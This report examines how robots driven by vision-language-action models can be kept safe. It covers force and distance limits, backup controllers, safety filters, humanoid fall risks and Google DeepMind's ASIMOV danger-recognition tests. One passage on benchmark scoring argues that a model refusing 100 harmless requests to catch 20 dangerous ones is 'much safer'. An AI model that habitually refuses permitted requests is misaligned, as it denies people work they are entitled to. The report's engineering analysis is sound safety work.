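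The local model has to learn to use outdated plans. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the remote network sometimes a current image and sometimes an old one, and train the whole system to produce the same correct movement in both cases. The remote network therefore learns to send information that changes slowly, such as what the task is, and the local network learns to correct the movement using its own current image. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) instead calls the remote VLA occasionally and uses a tiny local network to predict the movements in between.

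The main weakness of all these designs is that the local model is small and has less knowledge. When the child walks in, the local model may detect an obstacle and stop the arm. If only the planner can recognize that the pan contains hot oil, a better response has to wait for the next plan. A designer can make the local model larger, but then the robot needs the on-board computer that the server was supposed to replace.

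Splitting a single VLA between a server and the robot is usually slower than running it all on the robot. Jiang and colleagues calculated what happens when π0's image encoder and language model run on a server's B100 and its action expert runs on the robot's Thor. The action expert needs the language model's intermediate results, which come to about 15 megabytes, several hundred times the size of the camera data sent to the server. Sending them takes 43.7 ms over WiFi 7 and 257.7 ms over 5G, and the action expert then needs another 26.2 ms on the Thor. Over WiFi 7 the total is about 75 ms, compared with 52.6 ms for the whole model on the robot and 8.4 ms for the whole model on the server. The split was faster than running on board only over a very fast cable, which a robot that moves around a building cannot use.

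Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *EcoVLA*, reach a more favourable conclusion about splitting the model. For each request, their program chooses which stages to run on a Jetson Orin and which on a server with an RTX 4090, using the least energy that still supplies 20 actions a second. This allows one second for each chunk of 20 actions, a limit the Orin alone missed with four of the five models they tried. Compared with a fixed split, EcoVLA produced 58 percent more actions per joule with π0 and 236 percent more with OpenVLA.

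The two findings are compatible, because Jiang and colleagues looked for the shortest delay and Zhou and colleagues for the lowest energy use within a generous time limit. For π0.5, EcoVLA's lowest-energy arrangement took 902 ms and its faster one took 712 ms. The fixed split also slowed down the most when Zhou and colleagues cut the network's capacity from 200 to 50 megabits a second, whereas EcoVLA moved work back onto the robot. So splitting a model can save energy if a program keeps adjusting the split and the task allows a delay of most of a second. Zhou and colleagues measured time and energy but not whether robots completed their tasks with the model split this way.

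### Batteries, chips and shared servers

A desktop graphics card can severely shorten a robot's battery life, and a data-centre processor shortens it further. Chiam and colleagues put a humanoid's battery at about 2 kilowatt-hours and its normal consumption at a few hundred watts. One of NVIDIA's current data-centre processors draws 1,200 to 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling. By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, the processor alone would drain the battery in about an hour and a half, not in minutes as they write. A robot that runs for an hour and has to carry a liquid-cooling system is still of little use.

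The choice between a Thor and a server is closer. A robot that relies on a server still needs a board of 20 to 30 watts for its cameras and radio. A robot that draws 400 watts, including 130 for a Thor at full power, would run for five hours on 2 kilowatt-hours. With a 30-watt board instead of the Thor, it would run for six hours and 40 minutes. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite a larger effect from a Microsoft study, in which on-board computing shortened a robot's working time by up to 45 percent.

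A server can also save money because several robots can share one processor, while a robot's own processor goes unused whenever the robot is idle. Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots one processor could serve by running DreamZero on a B300, a newer relative of the B100. Each run gives a robot 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot stalls if the next answer takes longer than that. With seven robots taking turns, 99 percent of answers arrived within 1.16 seconds and none came too late. At that rate, a server with eight B300s could serve 56 robots.

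SemiAnalysis sells data about the chip industry, and the article advertises that data, so some of its estimates are hard for an outsider to check. The article openly states the limits of its test. The test assumed a round-trip network delay of 10 ms, which means a server on the same site. It also used a shortened form of DreamZero without the retraining meant to go with it, and nobody checked whether the robots would still do their tasks properly.

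The saving is also smaller than one might expect from the number 56. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a shared processor uses less of the scarce output of chip factories only when it serves more than about seven robots. DreamZero serves about seven, so it breaks even. It does save some memory chips, for which the threshold is about five. Divided among seven robots, the B300 draws 170 to 200 watts for each, more than a Thor at full power, but it runs a model that the Thor could not run at a useful speed.

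Robots can share a server much more easily when their models are smaller, because the processor can handle several robots' requests together. Robion, a program built by Adamopoulos and colleagues, served 64 robots with eight different VLAs on four processors, or 16 robots per processor, and at least 98 percent of the answers met their deadlines. If 2 percent are late, a robot that asks for movements twice a second gets a late answer about every 25 seconds. Movements in reserve can cover most of those gaps, but a maker has to plan for late answers as routine events.

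DreamZero's long chunks create a more serious problem near people. Suppose the robot takes a picture as it starts each chunk, carries out the whole chunk, and has no faster model on board. A child who appears just after one picture is first visible in the next, 1.6 seconds later. The robot begins the movements based on that picture after another 1.6 seconds, so it takes 3.2 seconds to respond. In that time, a child walking at one metre per second could cross the kitchen and reach the pan. A shared server of this kind could plan a robot's work in a home, but the robot would need an on-board system to watch for the child.

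## The case for safety that does not depend on the learned model

Nobody can prove that a VLA will keep a hot pan away from a child, whether the model runs on the robot or elsewhere. Many safety engineers therefore want an independent safety layer, meaning hardware or simple software that limits or stops the robot regardless of the learned model's commands. For the same reason, some robot makers build bodies too light and soft to do much damage.

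To verify a controller, engineers prove that its output stays within stated bounds for every input it could receive. They can do this for a braking program that reads a speed and a distance. A VLA reads images, and even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Nobody can define in terms of those numbers which images show a child, so engineers have no precise statement to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible. It recommends letting the learned controller act only while the conditions that make it safe hold.

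Such a layer could also make updates easier. If the safety argument depends on a gate that checks every command, a maker can replace the model without redoing the whole argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) presents this separation between model and safety argument as the design's main promise, but argues that a widely used way of certifying such gates undermines it.

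### Limiting how hard the robot can hit

Standards for industrial robots allow a robot to touch people if force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces those limits largely to a University of Mainz study, which measured how much force and pressure caused pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

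A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot contributes a moving mass *m*R, the body part a mass *m*H, and the flesh a spring of stiffness *k*. If *v* is the speed at impact and *F* the greatest force, then

½ × *m* × *v*² = *F*² ÷ 2*k*, where *m* = (*m*R × *m*H) ÷ (*m*R + *m*H)

highest permitted speed = *F*limit ÷ √(*k* × *m*)

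*Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which tests a pressure-sensitive covering for robots, uses a force limit of 280 newtons and a mass of 5.6 kg for a human arm. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the draft standard's rough method, which counts half the robot's total mass as taking part in the collision. By that method, if the arm's flesh has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a 30 kg robot could hit the arm at up to 0.51 metres per second without exceeding the limit, and a 91 kg robot at up to 0.46.

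The two speeds are close because the robot pushes a person's arm away if it is free to move. If a counter behind the arm stops it, the limits drop to 0.26 and 0.15 metres per second, and the stricter limit for sustained pressing would at least halve them again. So a light robot is a real advantage mainly when the person can't move away.

1X's NEO is both light and soft. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) describes a polymer lattice that covers the body from head to toe, and a tendon-based drive that 1X designed to make the limbs give way around people. Padding reduces *k* in the formula, the combined stiffness of robot and flesh. If it cuts *k* to a quarter of its original value, the peak force halves.

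Padding does little against slow squeezing, though. According to Oitzman, NEO can lift about 70 kg, which takes nearly 690 newtons, well over twice the limit in the example. A soft robot this strong still needs a cap on its motor current, or a sensor that detects contact and stops the arm. NEO can also carry about 25 kg, which raises its total weight from 30 kg to about 55 kg.

Some humanoids may be far from meeting contact limits. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure alleged that its robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The limits also have a gap for home use, because the Mainz volunteers were all adults and a three-year-old would need lower limits.

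### Keeping a distance

A robot that obeys contact limits has to move slowly even when nobody is near, because the limits assume that a collision could happen at any moment. Speed and separation monitoring avoids this by letting the robot move fast while people are far away. The robot must always be able to stop before somebody reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the distance this requires:

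required distance = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + braking distance + margins

The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The margins allow for a hand reaching past the sensor's detection line and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a standard planning figure for walking, while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, stopping after another 0.5 seconds.

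- The person covers 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 metres before it starts to brake.
- Braking takes 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres.
- The margins used in *Distributed Virtual Model Control* add up to 0.12 metres.

The total is 1.69 metres. The paper's example needs only 0.35 metres, because its arm moves at 0.3 metres per second and stops faster, and the person approaches at no more than 0.8 metres per second.

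A controller can also use the rule in reverse, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, to find how fast the robot may move at the current distance. With the figures above, the permitted speeds are:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 1.69 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.30 m | 0.73 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.06 m/s |
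| 0.44 m or less | 0 |

Factories often use something simpler. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows proportionally as someone crosses the warning field, and stops automatically (a protective stop) when they enter the protective field.

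As the table shows, the distance rule is awkward at home. A robot that must stand still within 44 centimetres of a person can't hand anybody a cup, and in a narrow kitchen it would spend much of its time moving very slowly. It could measure how the person is moving instead of assuming the worst. By the same formula, it could then move at 0.9 metres per second when somebody is standing still half a metre away, but a child can start running at any moment. *A General Safety Framework* describes a better approach, which uses the distance rule when people are far off and contact limits when they are close. The robot can then work beside somebody at a few tenths of a metre per second, provided that whatever might touch them is blunt and cool.

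Clutter is another difficulty, because a laser scanner at ankle height can't distinguish a child's leg from a chair leg. This hardly matters in a factory cell, where there are no stray chairs. In a dining room, the robot would keep stopping for furniture unless a program identified which shapes were people, and that program would probably be a learned one.

### A backup that takes over

Speed limits do not determine what a robot does after its model makes a mistake. The Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on dangerous machinery, adds a second controller for that situation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the architecture as a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe one, and a monitor that switches between them.

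The backup should work differently from the VLA rather than be a second copy of it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. Suppose a wheeled robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and reacts in 0.2 seconds. If engineers have proved that its brakes can slow it at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.45 metres to stop, and the monitor can leave the learned model in control until the robot is that close to the wall. If they can only prove 1 metre per second squared, the monitor has to switch at 0.70 metres, even if the brakes are much better. A cautious proof therefore makes the robot stop for dangers it could have avoided, and *Synergistic Simplex* describes such unnecessary takeovers as a known drawback of the design.

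*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces that drawback by giving the monitor several backup controllers and working out which states each can recover from under the current conditions. The system kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and also protected one whose main controller had learned by imitation. However, following a path is far easier than handling objects. Verified programs exist for stopping a wheeled base, but not for tasks such as putting a pan of oil safely back on a crowded counter.

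### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function makes smaller interventions than a backup controller. Engineers define a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the gap between the gripper and an obstacle. At every step a small program looks for the command closest to the model's own that does not let *h* shrink too quickly:

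choose the command *u* nearest to *u*VLA, so that rate of change of *h* ≥ −10 × *h*

The factor of 10 comes from AEGIS, a filter for VLAs that Hu, Liu and colleagues built in *VLSA* (2025). Under this rule, a gripper moving straight towards an obstacle at 0.2 metres per second keeps its full speed until the gap is 2 centimetres. The limit drops to 0.1 metres per second at 1 centimetre and keeps falling towards zero as the gap closes. The rule does not change the VLA's commands for movement along the obstacle or away from it.

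A two-centimetre gap is reasonable for a milk carton but much too small for a child, who may also be moving. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore builds the distance rule for people into the barrier. The barrier function *h* depends on the smallest gap that would occur while the robot braked, because that gap can be much smaller than the measured one.

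Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on 1,600 simulated tabletop tasks, in which they placed everyday objects in the robot's way. A vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) identified the most important obstacle, other software located it in space, and the filter corrected the arm's commands. The filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17 to 69 percent and the share of tasks completed from 58 to 68 percent, partly because the robot knocked fewer things over.

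Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified and measured the obstacle correctly. The remaining 31 percent of attempts show how much the guarantee depends on that condition. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, and the program that cleaned up the depth measurements sometimes made an obstacle look smaller than it was. The filter also did not account for the elbow or the rest of the arm. On the longest tasks, completion fell from 54 to 46 percent. Such failures happen partly because a correction can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as high above the table, where the VLA behaves erratically. Hu and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm, but published those results as video, not success rates.

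AEGIS has trouble with anything that moves, because it is too slow to question a vision-language model at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, built a faster filter called KNOWS. It tracks every movable object 20 times a second and reads from inside the VLA which one the robot is reaching for. That object is exempt, since the robot has to touch it, and the filter treats the others as obstacles. Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with an unfiltered π0.5 and with a filter that, like AEGIS, fixes the obstacle's position at the start. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the results were:

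| Obstacle | Filter | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 82% | 56% | 16% |
| Still | Position fixed at the start | 21% | 70% | 59% |
| Still | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 57% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| Moving | Position fixed at the start | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

When an obstacle moves, updating its position accounts for nearly all the improvement. But a robot that hits something in 27 percent of attempts isn't safe enough to work near a toddler. The test was also fairly easy, because the obstacles moved slowly enough for a competent filter to avoid them and none was a person.

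The high rate is partly due to the VLA. π0.5 was heading for a collision in most attempts, and KNOWS failed to prevent roughly a third of the collisions that happened without it. If a better VLA headed for a collision in 1 percent of attempts and KNOWS again missed a third, collisions would occur about once in 300 attempts. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) quotes a similar argument from Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies AI training data: if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong. Cass's company profits from the view that robots need more data, but the calculation above supports his point. Supporters of a safety layer can accept it too, because they want the layer for the model's failures, which should be rare.

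The independence of these filters is also debatable. The calculation at the heart of AEGIS is simple and takes about a third of a millisecond, but it uses information about the robot's surroundings that comes from learned networks. KNOWS relies on the VLA itself, so if the VLA reaches for the wrong object, the filter exempts that object. A maker who replaced the VLA would have to check the filter again, which loses much of the separation that makes a gate attractive. KNOWS also adds 49 milliseconds to every step, almost all of the 50 available, even on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. A robot's own computer would probably be too slow to run it without a lighter program for recognising objects.

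### When stopping means falling

All these methods eventually rely on the robot being able to stop, but a walking humanoid can't do that by cutting its power, because it would fall. The energy of the fall depends on the robot's mass and on the height of its centre of mass:

energy = mass × 9.81 × height

A 91 kg humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres releases about 800 joules when it falls, and a 30 kg one about 265. In the earlier example of a blow to the arm, the force limit corresponds to about half a joule. Only part of a fall's energy would go into a person underneath, and padding would spread the impact, but even the lighter robot's fall releases about 500 times that amount. Making a humanoid lighter therefore reduces the danger of a fall, but not to anywhere near the level engineers accept for contact.

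Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. The Siemens engineers built a small work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved cubes behind a light curtain. Certified parts detected an intruder and sent the order to stop. In an ordinary machine, a pair of switches would then cut the power. In Siemens' reference design, those switches fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. The humanoid instead has to stay powered to keep its balance, and it relies on software whose failure rate nobody has established.

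A walking robot also needs time to balance, because it has to finish any step it has started before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the stop alone. They put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds with ordinary radio delay, and nearly 1.3 seconds with the longest delay the system tolerates. At 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the 1.5-metre width of the work cell. The team also cut the robot's connection 12 times, and each time the robot came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds. The result is encouraging, but 12 successes in a row would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were one in ten.

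A humanoid therefore needs some way to judge whether it can still stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts the question as "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one network to bring a G1 to a standing stop and two others to predict whether the first would succeed. If either prediction is unfavourable at any of the last five checks, the robot stops trying to stay up and goes down with its joints damped.

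None of these networks needs information about what the robot was doing before the stop, so a maker could keep them when it changed the VLA. In simulation, the robot came to a standing stop in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts that began from unfamiliar human movements. The success rate started to drop at speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second. On a real G1, the robot failed to stop in 5 of 90 attempts during the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 during the hardest. Long and colleagues did not record the robot's posture in these trials and inferred the falls from the predictors' own output, so the counts are not a fully independent check.

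The strict rule protects the robot better than it protects people nearby. In one simulated set of 16,161 stops, a robot that always tried to stay upright would have fallen 797 times. The rule triggered a controlled fall in all but 31 of those cases, but also in 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. In total, the robot would have fallen about 2,290 times, nearly three times as often, though almost every fall would have been controlled. That may be a good tradeoff in an empty warehouse aisle, but it probably isn't next to a child unless the robot can also choose where to fall.

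Research on controlled falling has so far focused on protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) uses one network to predict unavoidable falls and another to move the limbs to protect expensive parts. According to Long and colleagues, its predictor gives over 400 milliseconds of warning with fewer than 0.1 percent false alarms. A child walking at one metre per second moves 40 centimetres in 400 milliseconds. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that padding cut the median impact pressure by 42 percent and let a humanoid survive more than thirty falls, when one or two had wrecked it before. Such padding would presumably also help a person under the robot, but the experiments measured damage to the robot.

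Using wheels is a more convincing reply. A wheeled base with its heavy parts near the floor stays upright when it loses power, and Ding and colleagues note that mature standards already exist for wheeled platforms. Such a robot can't climb stairs, and a tall one could still tip if it reached out with a heavy load. In a flat or a hospital ward, though, legs don't seem to add enough to justify the risk of a fall. Makers who insist on legs can limit walking speed so that the robot can nearly always stop.

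### Pans, knives and bleach

Even a protective stop that works perfectly can hurt somebody if the robot is carrying something like a pan of hot oil. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, as in the distance example, tilts the surface of a liquid by about 11 degrees. In a frying pan 28 centimetres across, that could raise the oil by almost 3 centimetres at the rim, and sloshing would add to it, so the stop might spill the oil.

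Force limits fail for a different reason with a knife. A padded hand might spread 50 newtons over 10 square centimetres of skin, while a blade concentrates the same force on perhaps one square millimetre, at a thousand times the pressure. The standard's pressure limits would forbid this, but the safety layer can't enforce them without information that the robot is holding a blade. As with the knob of a gas stove, the danger of an open bottle of bleach has little to do with force.

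Makers can restrict what the robot carries and where it goes. A payload limit is easy to enforce, since the arm can weigh whatever it picks up. It would keep the robot from lifting a full stockpot but not a kitchen knife, which weighs less than a mug. A no-go zone around the hob needs only a map and a reliable estimate of the robot's position. 1X went further and initially banned cooking.

Bans work less well for objects that can turn up anywhere, such as a knife left on the sofa or bleach poured into a drinks bottle. The robot must recognise such an object to refuse it, and no simple device outside the learned model can recognise it.

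## The case for teaching the model to recognise danger

A robot makes much the same movement whether it puts a bottle of bleach under the sink or in the fridge beside an open bowl of salad. Recognising that only the second is dangerous requires knowing that bleach is poisonous and that people eat salad. Recognising the danger in a cup at the edge of a table, or in a request to hand a toddler a hot drink, requires similar knowledge. Some researchers therefore want the learned model itself to recognise such dangers.

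Google DeepMind holds this view most explicitly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which its researchers wrote with Princeton University, says earlier work on robot safety focused mostly on avoiding collisions and other hazards close to the robot. Robots that interpret whole scenes and take spoken orders can do harm in more ways, but they also have more information to help them avoid it.

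Some orders are dangerous to carry out even if the robot moves safely. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for certifying robots, gives the example of a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." Handing over the insulin would not exceed any force limit, and no sensor on the arm could determine that the robot should refuse. The robot should recognise that it has no authority to give out medicine, decline without upsetting the resident, call a nurse and record what happened.

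### How the ASIMOV tests work

Google DeepMind measures how well models recognise danger with a series of tests called ASIMOV. Researchers can't put people in danger to see how a robot reacts, so they started from injuries that had already happened. For the first version, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* combined hospital injury reports with pictures of real scenes. Models that generate text and images then expanded this material into 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

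*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's technical report on the first models in its Gemini Robotics family, explains the scoring. A model judges whether something is safe, and the test compares its answer with a human judgement:

alignment rate = answers that match the human judgement ÷ all answers

The best alignment rate in the original paper was 84.3 percent, or about one wrong answer in six. Scores improved when the model worked from a "constitution", a written list of rules generated automatically from real-world data. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the alignment rate slightly differently, as the share of decisions that fit those rules. The two definitions can give different results if a rule is badly written, because a decision can follow the rule and still strike people as unsafe.

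A single accuracy rate also does not show which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose a home robot receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A model that approves everything scores 98 percent and misses all 20. A model that catches all 20 but also refuses 100 harmless requests scores 90 percent. The second model is much safer, unless its owner gets tired of having harmless requests refused and switches the check off.

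*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. The first tests whether a model can judge how risky a situation is and how bad the injury could be. The second tests whether the model respects the limits it is given for a particular robot body, such as its reach or the force it may use. The third uses generated videos in which a safe scene turns unsafe, and tests whether the model can detect the change and decide when to intervene. In an example of such an answer from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the model is shown a clip of a child near an electrical outlet. It identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last possible moment for intervening at 3.5 seconds.

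According to Eide and Holt's summary of the results, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke at least 30 percent of the constraints when they had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. They also understood danger better in text than in video. Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, is promoting its own certification scheme, so it benefits if benchmarks look inadequate. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones score much higher on similar tests.

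### From answering questions to running a robot

A model can pass this kind of test without controlling anything. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, instead tests a reasoning model that is in charge of a robot.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how that arrangement works. The reasoning model takes in video and speech and plans the steps of a task. A developer registers the VLA with it as a tool, alongside other programs such as one for navigation. To move something, the reasoning model sends the VLA an instruction, called a tool call. Every order therefore passes through the reasoning model, which could refuse it before the arm moves.

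Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists the four abilities that ASIMOV-Agentic tests. In a kitchen they might look like this:

- The model refuses a task that breaks an operating limit, such as lifting a full stockpot that is too heavy for the arm.
- It triggers a protective stop when a motor fails or a child comes too close.
- It keeps the VLA away from jobs that are impossible or too unlike its training, such as catching a falling plate.
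- It asks a person for help when the order or the scene is unclear, for example when someone wants "the bottle" and there are two.

The last two matter because a VLA has no natural way to decline an order. On-Device 2 outputs only movements, not text. Google DeepMind counts this as a safety advantage because the model cannot write anything offensive. But the model also cannot signal uncertainty to the owner about which bottle holds the vinegar, and it will output some movement even when the order is impossible.

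Judging feasibility is hard because the reasoning model has to predict what a different model, the VLA, can do. If it overestimates the VLA, it will send it to move a pan the VLA cannot hold level, and if it underestimates the VLA, it will keep calling the owner about tasks the VLA could do.

### What ER 2 scores

Hansen and Xu's announcement gives no results for ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind left to a separate safety report. It does chart two other safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for a company that sells customer-service software, copied out the values for Gemini Robotics ER 2, its predecessor ER 1.6, and two general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

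| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Human proximity (1 metre) | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, so Google doubled its score on safety instructions in about four months. These are Google's own tests of its own product, but rival models came close to its score on instructions, which suggests that good general models pick up much of this ability without special training for robots. Nor does a model sold for robotics necessarily do better on these tests. In the spring, a developer who chose Google's latest robotics model got one that did worse on both tests than the two general-purpose models.

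The proximity score of 93 percent still leaves many mistakes. If people came near a home robot 30 times a day and it misjudged 7 percent of those occasions, it would make about two mistakes a day. Some would be false alarms, which are only annoying. The robot also sees each person in more than one picture, so a later picture may correct an earlier error. That helps less when a child is half hidden behind a table, because she will probably be half hidden in the next picture too.

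Timing is a bigger problem than accuracy. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. If a child walking at one metre per second comes within a metre of the robot just after one image, the child could reach it before the next. A perfect detector would then be too late even with no computing or network delay. In the previous section's example, the distance rule required 1.69 metres of clearance with a reaction time of only 0.2 seconds.

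ER 2 also judges the timing of events imprecisely. In tests where the model must identify when something happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, Hansen and Xu report 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, an error of that size leaves the cup about 48 millilitres too full or too empty, and the same error with boiling water could scald somebody.

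Hansen and Xu found that after ER 2 stops a humanoid because someone is nearby, it restarts the robot only once the area is clear. The stop is a useful extra precaution, but a laser scanner does the same job faster. ER 2 is better suited to dangers that stay in place long enough for a slow model to detect, such as the bleach beside the salad, and it can check for those before the robot starts moving.

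### When the connection fails

Google has advised developers from the start not to rely on its on-board VLA alone. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommended pairing it with a reasoning model for semantic safety, and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The July 2026 card repeats this advice, adds balance to the controllers' tasks, and lists safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware as a further layer.

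ER 2 runs online, so a robot that loses its connection also loses its semantic safety layer. On-Device 2 can still carry the pan, and the low-level controllers can still limit the robot's force, but nothing left in the system checks whether the bottle holds bleach, refuses a dangerous order or sends the owner a question. The VLA may have learned some caution from its training data, which Google filtered for safety. How much is unclear, because the safety measures named in the 2026 card are collision rates, motion quality and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, none of which tests whether the model can identify what the robot is holding.

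Google's terms of use create another difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this rules out a kitchen robot that carries hot oil. A maker who used Google's layered design in a home robot would therefore need different terms or another company's reasoning model.

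Planning ahead could cover part of the gap. Most of what a robot needs to know about bleach stays true for months. While the robot is online, the reasoning model could label everything in the cupboards and store the list on the robot. During an outage, the robot would handle only the objects on the list and refuse unfamiliar requests. This would work for a bottle in its usual place, but not if somebody had since poured the bleach into a lemonade bottle. The robot would also need its own sensors to detect a person walking in.

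### Whether a small model could do the job on board

A more complete solution is to run a second, smaller reasoning model on the robot, but the early evidence was discouraging. Eide and Holt report that in ASIMOV-2.0, smaller models meant to run on devices scored lower than large ones in data centres. In Ahmad and colleagues' comparison, a 2-billion-parameter model also did worse than an 11-billion-parameter one.

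Some of the best safety results also depend on a method that is slow on small computers. Jindal and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning about a robot's limits before answering, which gave the best results on the constraint tests and lets a person check the reasoning afterwards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also describes explicit reasoning about safety violations as part of how its models keep a robot safe. At VLA-0's speed on a Jetson Thor, 100 tokens of reasoning would take about three seconds, during which the VLA might have to share the processor. That delay is acceptable before picking up an unknown bottle but far too long when a child is running towards the pan.

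However, better training may matter more than model size. Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line of models, and ER 2 scored higher on both safety tests than the two general-purpose models. This suggests that a developer can improve safety a great deal without using the largest model available. It does not show that a robot could run an equally good model on board, because Flash runs in a data centre.

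A robot could also carry a program that only judges danger. VLESA, summarised in Awesome Papers, an index of research abstracts, is designed for actions whose danger depends on a person's goal, such as picking up a knife, which is normal when slicing bread but alarming during an argument. It watches first-person video, infers the person's goal and predicts their next action. A separately trained filter then scores possible actions against that goal and steers the system away from dangerous ones. VLESA reports that the filter raised the safety of the chosen actions by more than 41 percentage points.

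Training material for such programs is becoming easier to find. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 40,000 examples for teaching models about physical safety. A local checker that knows a few hundred common household dangers therefore looks achievable. The insulin request is much harder for a small model, because the model must know who is asking and what they are allowed to have. Neither the summary of On-Device 2 nor the ER 2 announcement gives a semantic-safety score for a model that fits on a robot.

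### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

Even a very high score on these tests would not guarantee safety. Google DeepMind describes its models' ability to stop when a person enters the work area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers call a device safety-rated when they have established how often it fails and what happens when it does. A detector that missed a person once in 1,000 hours would fail more than 600,000 times as often as the power-cutting switches in Siemens' reference design. A benchmark score cannot establish even that failure rate, because it counts correct answers rather than failures per hour.

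*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a trial in a controlled environment in which a park-cleaning robot's camera failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill. The researchers saw this as a reason to test the robot's bumper more thoroughly, since the bumper was safety-rated and the camera had no safety function. The bumper works even when the camera misses something, but it would not help with an open bottle of bleach.

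A model can also describe a hazard correctly and then act unsafely. Failure First's *AGENTSAFE*, a summary of research by Ying and colleagues, describes a test of nine vision-language models on 1,350 hazardous tasks in a simulated home. The test separately scores whether a model detects the danger, plans around it and carries out a safe plan. The models repeatedly failed to behave safely after detecting a danger.

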